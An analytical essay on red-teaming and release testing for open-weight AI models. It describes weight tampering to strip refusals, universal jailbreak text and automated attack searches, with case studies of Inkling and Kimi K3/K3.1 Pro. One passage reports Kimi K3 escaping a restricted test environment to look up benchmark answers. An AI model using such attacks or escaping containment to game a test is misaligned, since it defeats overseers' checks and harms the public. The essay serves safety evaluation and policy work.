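Contractors bring specialised skills and some independence from the developer. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might escape human control. But a contractor that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to be too harsh. Clymer and colleagues propose paying red teamers large sums for successful attacks and making sure they own no shares in the developer.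 Paying for success also encourages testers to exaggerate, so someone else should confirm their findings.

A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for income and may know things a company can't. The UK government argues that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and didn't intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". The confidentiality also makes the tests harder for outsiders to check, and the company still has to decide for itself whether to release the model.

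Tern's developer therefore divides the work. Its own staff alter the weights, a contractor writes and keeps a second set of questions and attacks that the company never sees, and biologists at a government institute grade the answers that could decide the result.

Outside testers need more than chat access to the model. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends telling red teams at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would know, and protecting them from legal action. Without this access and information, the contractor could try only weaker attacks than those available to the public the day after release. The contractor can work on the company's computers, where it can alter the weights but not download them.

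### Protecting the altered models

A copy of Tern that answers every dangerous question is riskier than Tern itself, and so is a file of working jailbreaks for a model about to become public. If somebody steals the altered copy during the test, the effect is much the same as publishing it.

The company needs security in place before the attacks begin. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting which employees can access a model's weights, requiring two people to approve it, and blocking transfers of very large files. It also wants developers to consider insiders who might help an attacker. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss.

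Tern's developer keeps the altered copies and the jailbreaks on separate computers and logs every use. After the decision, it deletes the copies but keeps a restricted record of how it made them, so that it can repeat the test. The guidelines don't discuss deletion, but it is a sensible precaution because the company gains little by storing copies it can make again.

### Checking the judge and running the attacks

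Before the search starts, specialists label 300 answers from the company's previous model and find that 100 give usable harmful help. The automated judge catches only 80 of these, so the company makes it stricter. It then catches 96, but also wrongly flags 30 of the other 200. These false flags are acceptable because people will read every flagged answer. Without this check, the search would have missed about a fifth of the harmful answers it produced. FAR.AI checked its judge in a similar way for its leaderboard. The company also fixes the judge's version, as Russinovich did with a dated release of GPT-4.1, so that an update can't change the scores partway through the test.

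It then divides $500,000 into $50,000 for prompt search, $250,000 for tampering, $100,000 for human testers and $100,000 for a second round. Thinking Machines also ran internal tests, outside red teaming and adversarial fine-tuning as separate exercises. Keeping the budgets separate is an inference. It is meant to stop prompt search, which produces findings within hours, from using up the money before the slower tampering work has produced any results.

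The criminal group in the threat profile has twice the company's tampering budget. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says developers should account for such gaps, and suggests compensating by making the red team's task easier. The company therefore gives its tampering team the software and data it used to train Tern, which the criminal group wouldn't have.

The team's first altered copy answers only 31% of the biology questions, well below the limit. But it still refuses 35% of harmful requests, so the low score may only mean that the attack was poor. When an attack failed, Russinovich's rule was to search harder for a better one and give the defence no credit. He accepted an attack only if the altered model refused at most 20% of test requests, produced broken text at most 25% of the time, and gave answers that actually complied with the requests. Tern's testers adopt the same limits and keep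 going. Their next copy refuses 2% of requests and answers 47% of the questions.

Human testers work at the same time. IAPS (2024), an American policy institute, advised NIST that red teams should simulate well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers. One of Tern's testers finds that the model can tell from a photograph why an experiment failed. The biology questions are all text, so the company adds a separate set with images, under the same limits, and records the date and reason. Russinovich also made dated amendments to his rules. A sensible restriction, though he does not state it, is that no change made after testing begins may make the test easier.

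### Confirming, repairing and testing again

The judge flags answers to 61 of the 200 harmful requests. Two specialists read the flagged answers without knowing which attack produced each one, and confirm 22 as usable. They grade five of these as serious because they contain help that is hard to find elsewhere. Without this review, the company might fail Tern because of the judge's mistakes, or spend weeks fixing harmless answers.

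Human confirmation can also overturn a favourable automated result. Russinovich needed reference answers to measure how much an attacker could recover from his largest model. An automated check approved them, which required at least 50% to be fully usable. When people graded two sets without seeing the automated verdicts, they found only 29% and 37.5% fully usable. Russinovich then treated that part of the results as exploratory.

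Tern fails the first round. The altered copy scored 47%, with a range that reaches 52%, and its lead over the best downloadable model could be as much as 14 points. Jailbreaks worked on more than twice as many requests as the rule allows. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider modifying or delaying a release if they can't adequately manage a risk.

Training Tern to refuse the 22 requests would fix only the jailbreaks. Anyone who removed the refusals would still have a model that answers 47% of the biology questions. The company therefore also returns to a version saved before the last stage of training and repeats that stage without the specialist biology texts, which takes six weeks. Filtering may work less well for real developers, since OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data had little effect on gpt-oss.

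The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends repeating the red teaming with any new safeguards in place. The company freezes the repaired model, records its fingerprint and runs the old test again. The contractor then uses the questions and attacks it has kept secret. The table gives the best estimate for each measure and, where the rule uses it, the upper end of the range in brackets.

| Measure | Limit | First version | Repaired, old test | Repaired, unseen test |
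|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered by altered copy | 50% | 47% (52%) | 34% (39%) | 41% (46%) |
| Lead over best downloadable model, in points | 10 | 7 (14) | −6 (1) | 2 (9) |
| Requests with a successful jailbreak, of 200 | 10 | 22 | 3 | 9 |

The repaired model passes both the old test and the new one, but it looks considerably safer on the old test. The company had used the old test's questions to choose which texts to remove, and had trained Tern against the old jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by not training on the red team's queries, except when patching a weakness during operation. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, the researchers ran the reserved models last and read the results only once.

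The contractor's questions are no longer secret once the company has seen the results. Testing another repair would require a third set of questions, and each attempt would give Tern another chance to pass by luck. The guidelines don't include a limit on retests, so the company sets its own limit of two in total.

### Deciding and reporting

A pass permits publication but doesn't require it. Tern also stays within the limits on the image questions, but its jailbreak result is only two requests away from failing. The people deciding whether to publish should see how narrow that margin is, along with any disagreement among the testers. Their pay should not depend on the launch date. Clymer and colleagues want this kind of independence for red teamers, and this rule extends it to the company's managers.

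Tern's developer can publish the weights immediately, offer the model first as a hosted service, or wait. Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate steps such as hosted access for models whose risk is tolerable only with restrictions. The developer gives biosecurity researchers a month of hosted access. If they find nothing that breaks the rule, the developer will check the fingerprint and upload the files.

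A passing result can become outdated during that month. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a new agent framework, or a new way of getting round safeguards, can change what users get out of an existing model. If one appears, the company should repeat the relevant part of the test before publishing the weights, because afterwards it could only warn people about the result.

The UK AI Security Institute wants developers to show outside reviewers their justification for relying on their safeguards, and sees value in publishing a redacted version. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers for as much detail about methods and results as they can give without endangering the public. Wallace and colleagues described their training of gpt-oss only in general terms and judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the small amount of help this might give attackers.

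Tern's public report gives the fingerprint, the threat profiles, the pass rule and its date, the budgets, the judge's error rates and the results of both rounds. It also discloses whether the model could reason at length before answering, as Tse and colleagues want model documentation to do. The company reports that nine requests still produced usable help and names the type of harm, but withholds the jailbreaks, the dangerous answers and the settings used for tampering. It shares the jailbreaks privately with developers whose models may have the same weakness, before Tern's release gives attackers a chance to find them.

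If Tern had failed again, the company should still have published a report. The guidelines don't directly discuss this case, but if developers report only on the models they release, outsiders can't tell whether these tests ever prevent a release.

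## How test results have entered decisions to publish weights

Tern's fictional developer wrote its rule before seeing any results, so outsiders could check whether it followed the rule. Real developers have kept more discretion. In the best-documented cases, the developer tested a model, concluded that it was about as dangerous as models people could already use, and published the weights.

### Marginal and absolute risk

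Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the risk from the model's help, regardless of what else is available. Suppose a new model can solve 60% of the problems a novice would face in making a biological weapon, and a model that anyone can download solves 58%. The new model's absolute risk is high, but its marginal risk is low, because the novice could get nearly the same help without it.

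Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights would add. The developer specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and assesses how well current defences cope with it. It then presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states its assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was too limited to establish how much risk open models added.

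The U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also focused on marginal risk in its review of open weights. NTIA's *Public Safety* called the added risk of hacking uncertain and concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. Both judgements were about much weaker models than today's.

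Judging releases by marginal risk keeps developers from withholding models when doing so would protect almost nobody. But the marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) mentions closed models and older technologies as baselines. Closed models are an awkward baseline because their developers can filter requests and ban users. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used a copy of o3 without refusals to represent the most an adversary could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a request into harmless parts. Real attackers would probably get less, so this comparison can make an open model's marginal risk look smaller than it is.

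Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. If a developer published a model that only matched the best existing one on every dangerous task but ran on a laptop, many more people could misuse it, even though its scores were no higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison ignored such differences, including how easily people can run or fine-tune each model and how often it hallucinates.

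The main objection to relying on marginal risk, which also applied to one of Tern's limits, is that small increases accumulate. If b₀ is the dangerous-capability score of the best downloadable model today, and m is the largest increase that developers will accept, the best available score after k releases can be as high as

bₖ = b₀ + k × m

The rule puts no limit on k, and each model could come from a different company. Measurement error adds to the problem. Some confidence intervals in OpenAI's tests were several percentage points wide, so a developer could easily record a real gain of three points as no difference.

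In the same paper that supported publishing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues concede that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of danger even if no single release raised it by much. They say developers should therefore consider absolute risk too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and says that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

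A fixed limit would cap the score at a value A, however many models came before. But Tse and colleagues noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds for open-weight models. They argue that these limits should be stricter than those for hosted models, because a hosted model's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. A fixed limit also loses much of its value once another developer has published a model that scores above it, as could have happened with Tern.

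### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Even a compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, so few people could run it at home.

Thinking Machines' own tests of Inkling covered three areas. One set measured Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another tested general misuse, including tasks where the model could use tools. The last paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. The company found Inkling in line with other open-weight models in all three areas.

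Depending on the subject, the four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release found either no capability that meaningfully increased risk beyond existing open-weight models, or no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second standard is easy to meet, because FAR.AI had already made one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comply with harmful requests at least 98% of the time.

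Some scores in the model card show how little a refusal test can reveal. FORTRESS includes both adversarial and harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
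| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same score on StrongREJECT, although DeepSeek's safeguards failed almost completely against FAR.AI's simple attacks. On FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, Inkling did clearly better than DeepSeek and best of the open-weight models. But those prompts don't adapt to the model being tested, so the result can't show how well Inkling would withstand a search for attacks.

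Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It reports that the copies gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This test matters most for a release decision because it doesn't depend on refusals. The company describes training the copies only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines doesn't give the copies' scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was.

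Thinking Machines concluded from all this that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It admitted that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly. The company considers this typical of open-weight models and advises businesses to add filters, but an attacker can leave them out.

Inkling's tests came early enough that a bad result could have delayed the release. But Thinking Machines published no stop conditions, so nobody outside the company knows how bad the result would have had to be. The company's accounts don't mention an automated attack search, although its outside testers may have used one. The decision was therefore a documented judgement about marginal risk, which falls short of a release test.

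### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of K3's hacking skills.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

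In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

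K3's marginal risk therefore looked small compared with the best closed models but considerably larger compared with the best open one. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Its six-step lead over GLM-5.2 was probably the more relevant comparison for someone who wanted a downloadable hacking tool.

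The assessment was limited, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the institutes called it preliminary. They ran automated capability tests and did not search for jailbreaks. They also did not report fine-tuning K3, so the results don't show how much more capable an attacker could make it.

Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that Moonshot went ahead and published the weights. It could have postponed publication after reading the assessment, but its deadline was only four days away and it had not said in advance what finding would change its plans. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August, after the weights were published, K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. By then Moonshot could no longer withdraw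 the model.

### The hacking data removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI handled its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, differently. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It then removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

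To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An AI agent got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin reports the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
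| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data kept | 90.5% |

Removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and even that is uncertain. All four percentages would fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks without the data, which could easily be due to chance.

K3's results also show that a score of zero on one test can understate a model's ability. K3 never ran arbitrary code when tested on the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, but it succeeded a third of the time on Moonshot's test, which required the same outcome against other software. K3 received different information and a different number of attempts in each test.

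AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a standard of marginal risk, with the best models anywhere as the baseline, so the permitted level of cyber capability rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model. According to Maier, the company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

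The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. K3.1 Pro scored almost 48 points higher than Moonshot's previous open-weight model, but about five points lower than DeepSeek's. If Moonshot had kept the security data, K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points higher than DeepSeek's model. The test has 21 tasks, so each five-point gap is a single task.

Moonshot also defended the release by arguing that open models help people secure old software that seldom gets a security review, and that such skills should spread gradually. The first claim is plausible, since finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. But Moonshot's test measured only attacks, so it can't show whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

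The with-and-without comparison is still valuable, and few developers have published anything like it. Moonshot measured a dangerous skill, changed the training to reduce it and measured again, so the test affected what the company published, though not necessarily its decision to publish. The comparison doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the skill by training the model on security material. Maier's account doesn't mention any attempt to do this or any search for jailbreaks. Moonshot announced its principle together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the principle was already a rule beforehand.

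### What outsiders found in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November and published them that month. On 9 November, FAR.AI released the results of its own test. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under one simple attack that used the same text every time. The attack worked in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

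FAR.AI's figures measure how often the model complied, not whether its answers would work. The finding adds little about attackers who can retrain the model. It matters more for people who can't retrain a model with nearly three trillion parameters but can use a copy that someone else runs without filters, because they don't need to search for a jailbreak if one piece of text works on nearly every request.

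Moonshot could have tried this attack before publishing the weights. FAR.AI had reported much the same weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier, using attacks that each took at most about two and a half hours of an attacker's time. A release test that included known attacks on similar models would have had a good chance of exposing K3.1 Pro's weakness. Once the weights were public, Moonshot could protect only the copies it hosted.

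On 8 December, AISI published results from testing K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the one it had used for K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. On a network with real-time antivirus software and patched machines, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that K3.1 Pro can sometimes break into a network with basic protection.

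*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although it refused almost all of FAR.AI's direct requests. The model may have treated the simulated attacks as legitimate security work, or its refusal training may not have covered long tasks with tools. In either case, a test of only harmful questions would not have revealed the problem.

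The comparison with Mythos 5 is roughly consistent with Moonshot's claim to be a few months behind the closed frontier, since Anthropic has more capable models. It also shows the weakness of judging risk by that gap, which can stay the same while open-weight models become more capable. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. In December, it found that the gap had broadly held while the hacking skill available to anyone who downloads a model had risen.

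### Publishing in stages

In a staged release, a developer expands access in steps and checks for problems before each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends offering a model as a hosted service first, to trusted partners or the public, and publishing the weights only if the developer is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Problems that appear while the model is hosted do less damage because the developer can still change it or shut it down.

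Thinking Machines argues more broadly that safety depends partly on how well prepared everyone else is, and that releasing a model in stages gives them time to prepare. It cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so they could strengthen their defences before the public had access. Similarly, security researchers privately warn software companies about flaws and give them time to issue fixes.

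Thinking Machines proposes several kinds of access before publication:

- Security teams use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it, for example into a tool that detects attacks.
- Vetted researchers study its internals and measure how dangerous it could become.
- The public uses it under monitoring, so that the developer can see how people try to misuse it.

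The company doesn't think these stages should lead automatically to open weights. For instance, a model might remain hosted until software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit, which would reduce the absolute risk of publishing it. Waiting until a rival published an equally capable model would reduce only the marginal risk.

Releasing a model in stages has drawbacks. Each expansion of access lets in some people who will misuse the model, and defences built around an old model may be out of date by the time the weights are published. Monitoring can mislead, because a careful criminal may wait for a copy that nobody is watching. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in this approach, since it sells the fine-tuning service that would provide one of the stages, although such a service does give customers many of the benefits of open weights.

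Thinking Machines has not decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready, which is the larger gap in the proposal. Without such conditions, a staged release can proceed on a fixed schedule regardless of the evidence. Moonshot hosted K3 for 11 days before its deadline for releasing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for about 12. The UK–US assessment of K3 came a week into those 11 days, but both major outside findings about K3.1 Pro came after that model's deadline.

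AISI ran its tests on the hosted version of K3.1 Pro, so it did not need the published weights. If Moonshot had waited for those results and FAR.AI's, the weights would have come out about five weeks later. Defenders and researchers would have lost five weeks of use, a real loss but a small one compared with a decision nobody can reverse. But waiting would have achieved little unless Moonshot had first decided which results would make it delay the release further.

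### Other releases, and whether a test has stopped one

Developers of many open-weight models have published much less about dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues point out that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 used the models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts to estimate possible harm. Those rates describe only the unmodified model.

More recent announcements can also leave open how well a model would help with an attack once someone had altered it. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as a fully open-weight model for software engineering and other agent work. Its announcement ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks, but behind K3.1 Pro on two agent tests. Coding and agent scores don't measure how useful an altered model would be in an attack, although K3.1 Pro shows that training on general coding data can produce hacking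 skill.

Ergo's scores also show how the chain of small steps could continue. A developer about to publish a model slightly weaker than K3.1 Pro could argue that it adds no marginal risk, because K3.1 Pro is already available. Before November, the developer would have had to compare its model with a weaker one, so the same model would have had a higher marginal risk.

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss came closer to a release test than Moonshot's or Thinking Machines' did. OpenAI finished testing before publishing the weights and said it had thresholds, which it kept secret, so a finding of High capability could have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues say only that their results "contributed to" the decision. OpenAI also considered threat models and safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the results were decisive.

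None of these three companies has reported withholding an open-weight model because it failed a test. Every model they wanted to publish may have been safe enough by their own standards. It is also possible that they fixed or abandoned dangerous models without saying so, or that no plausible result would have stopped them. Moonshot's changes to K3.1 Pro show that testing can alter a model before release. No developer is yet publicly known to have withheld the weights of a finished open-weight model after it failed a rule set in advance.

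## Whether the test should be compulsory

Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose how to test their open-weight models and what to do about the results. A law could instead require developers to run a release test and withhold the weights of any model that fails. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States, California or China imposes both requirements, and none requires an automated attack search.

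### What the rules require

The EU comes closest to making such a test compulsory. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most capable models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, stresses evaluation before a model first goes on the market, and allows either the developer or independent outsiders to do the testing.

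Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a law firm's guide to the Act, explains that open-source models are exempt from some of the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) only if they pose no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same additional obligations as other developers of such models, including notifying the Commission during development.

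Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often require companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

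The code also covers attackers who alter a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires testers to draw out a model's abilities as fully as likely misusers could, and gives fine-tuning as one possible method. A developer that tested only an open-weight model's refusals would struggle to meet this standard. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the developer must also consider test results when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

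Article 55 doesn't mention automated search. A regulator could argue that the state of the art now includes it, since automated attackers have overtaken the average human competitor in at least one kind of attack. A developer could answer that a strong human team also meets the standard. The article requires developers to reduce the risks they find, but it doesn't specify a test result that would oblige them to keep the weights private.

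The US federal review is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this review to create a compulsory licence or clearance for publishing a model.

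The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework for carrying it out apparently exempts open ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption after White House officials met technology companies on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American media reports, adds that the government might still review open-weight models later if their capabilities jumped. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check these accounts against it.

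California's law on frontier AI mainly requires disclosure. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the features the law shares with two other state laws: transparency duties, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and liability caps of $1 million to $3 million. Disclosure can reveal that a developer did little testing, but it doesn't require the developer to do more.

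China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025 and found that they dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. That review is more than a year old, so China may have added requirements since.

Several American proposals would go further than the current rules. One draft bill would require state-licensed organisations to audit large developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the same draft would restrict state regulation for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the power to stop dangerous releases.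 OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

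### The argument for compulsion

The case for a compulsory test depends on five premises:

1. Nobody can take back published weights.
2. Attackers will run the same searches on the model that a tester could have run.
3. A safeguard that fails such a search doesn't deserve trust.
4. The test result is informative about the harm people could do with the published model.
5. The test's cost is reasonable compared with the harm it could prevent.

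These premises support testing, but a law is necessary only if some developers wouldn't test voluntarily. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives an example. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. When testing is voluntary, developers that test pay for it and lose time to competitors that don't test. A law would remove this disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

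### Can a government undo a release?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could work. People usually download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after publication if the government applies them at the right points.

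If they are correct, a government could wait for signs of harm and then restrict the model, instead of making every developer test before release. But a late ban, like a takedown by a hosting site, would mostly stop casual users and law-abiding businesses, not a criminal group that already had the weights. MacCarthy wants bans to enforce the results of safety reviews, not to replace testing.

A more serious objection is that withholding weights achieves little when an equally dangerous model is already available. But without testing the new model, the developer can't know whether it is more dangerous than the existing one.

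### Will attackers run the same searches?

*Claudini* released its evaluation code and all the attack algorithms its agents discovered. An attacker wouldn't need a closed model to continue the work. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, designed an algorithm that did about as well as the best one from Claude Opus 4.6 on new random-sequence targets. On a small version of Meta-SecAlign, which is trained to resist prompt injection, Kimi's algorithm succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%. However, the best algorithm from GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, was worse than the best earlier method with tuned settings. Still, a company that bans an attacker's account can't stop them from running a similar search on other hardware.

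*Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, because the algorithms don't make jailbreaks dramatically stronger and need access to the target's internal calculations. The second reason is reassuring for hosted models but not for open ones.

Critics could reply that few criminals will bother with a sophisticated prompt search when they can remove a model's refusals in minutes. This is probably true of anyone able to edit the weights. The second premise therefore needs rewording, since attackers will use whatever works with the least effort, and a compulsory test should include tampering with the weights. Prompt attacks still matter when attackers use a copy that someone else runs, as FAR.AI showed with a single piece of text for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

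### The "minimum bar"

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand a search for attacks by AI research agents, and that a defence that fails has no credible claim to be robust. This extends the older principle that testers should design their attacks for the particular defence, a principle that the results of Nasr and colleagues strongly support.

But the claim is about defences, and it doesn't follow that a developer should withhold every model whose defences fail. Suppose an automated search quickly breaks one model's refusals, but the model's answers about dangerous organisms contain nothing beyond an ordinary textbook. A second model withstands every prompt search, but after an afternoon of fine-tuning it gives competent advice to weapon makers. A developer that applied the minimum bar only to prompts would release the second model and withhold the first, even though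 the first is harmless.

If a safeguard fails the test, that means only that the developer can no longer use it as a reason to publish the weights. The developer then has to show that the model would be acceptable without the safeguard, for instance because it lacks dangerous knowledge.

The minimum bar could also amount to a ban if meeting it were a condition of release. All 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* were vulnerable to at least one form of tampering, and search programs keep improving, so a developer starting to train a model couldn't know which attacks it would eventually have to withstand. One solution is to apply the bar to developers' claims instead. A law could forbid a company from citing a safeguard in its safety case unless the safeguard had survived an up-to-date search. A separate limit on the altered model's dangerous abilities would determine whether the company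 could publish. The company could still include a weaker safeguard, which may stop casual misuse, but that safeguard wouldn't count toward passing.

### Does the result predict harm?

Many people consider safety tests on open weights pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, although MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer would have worked.

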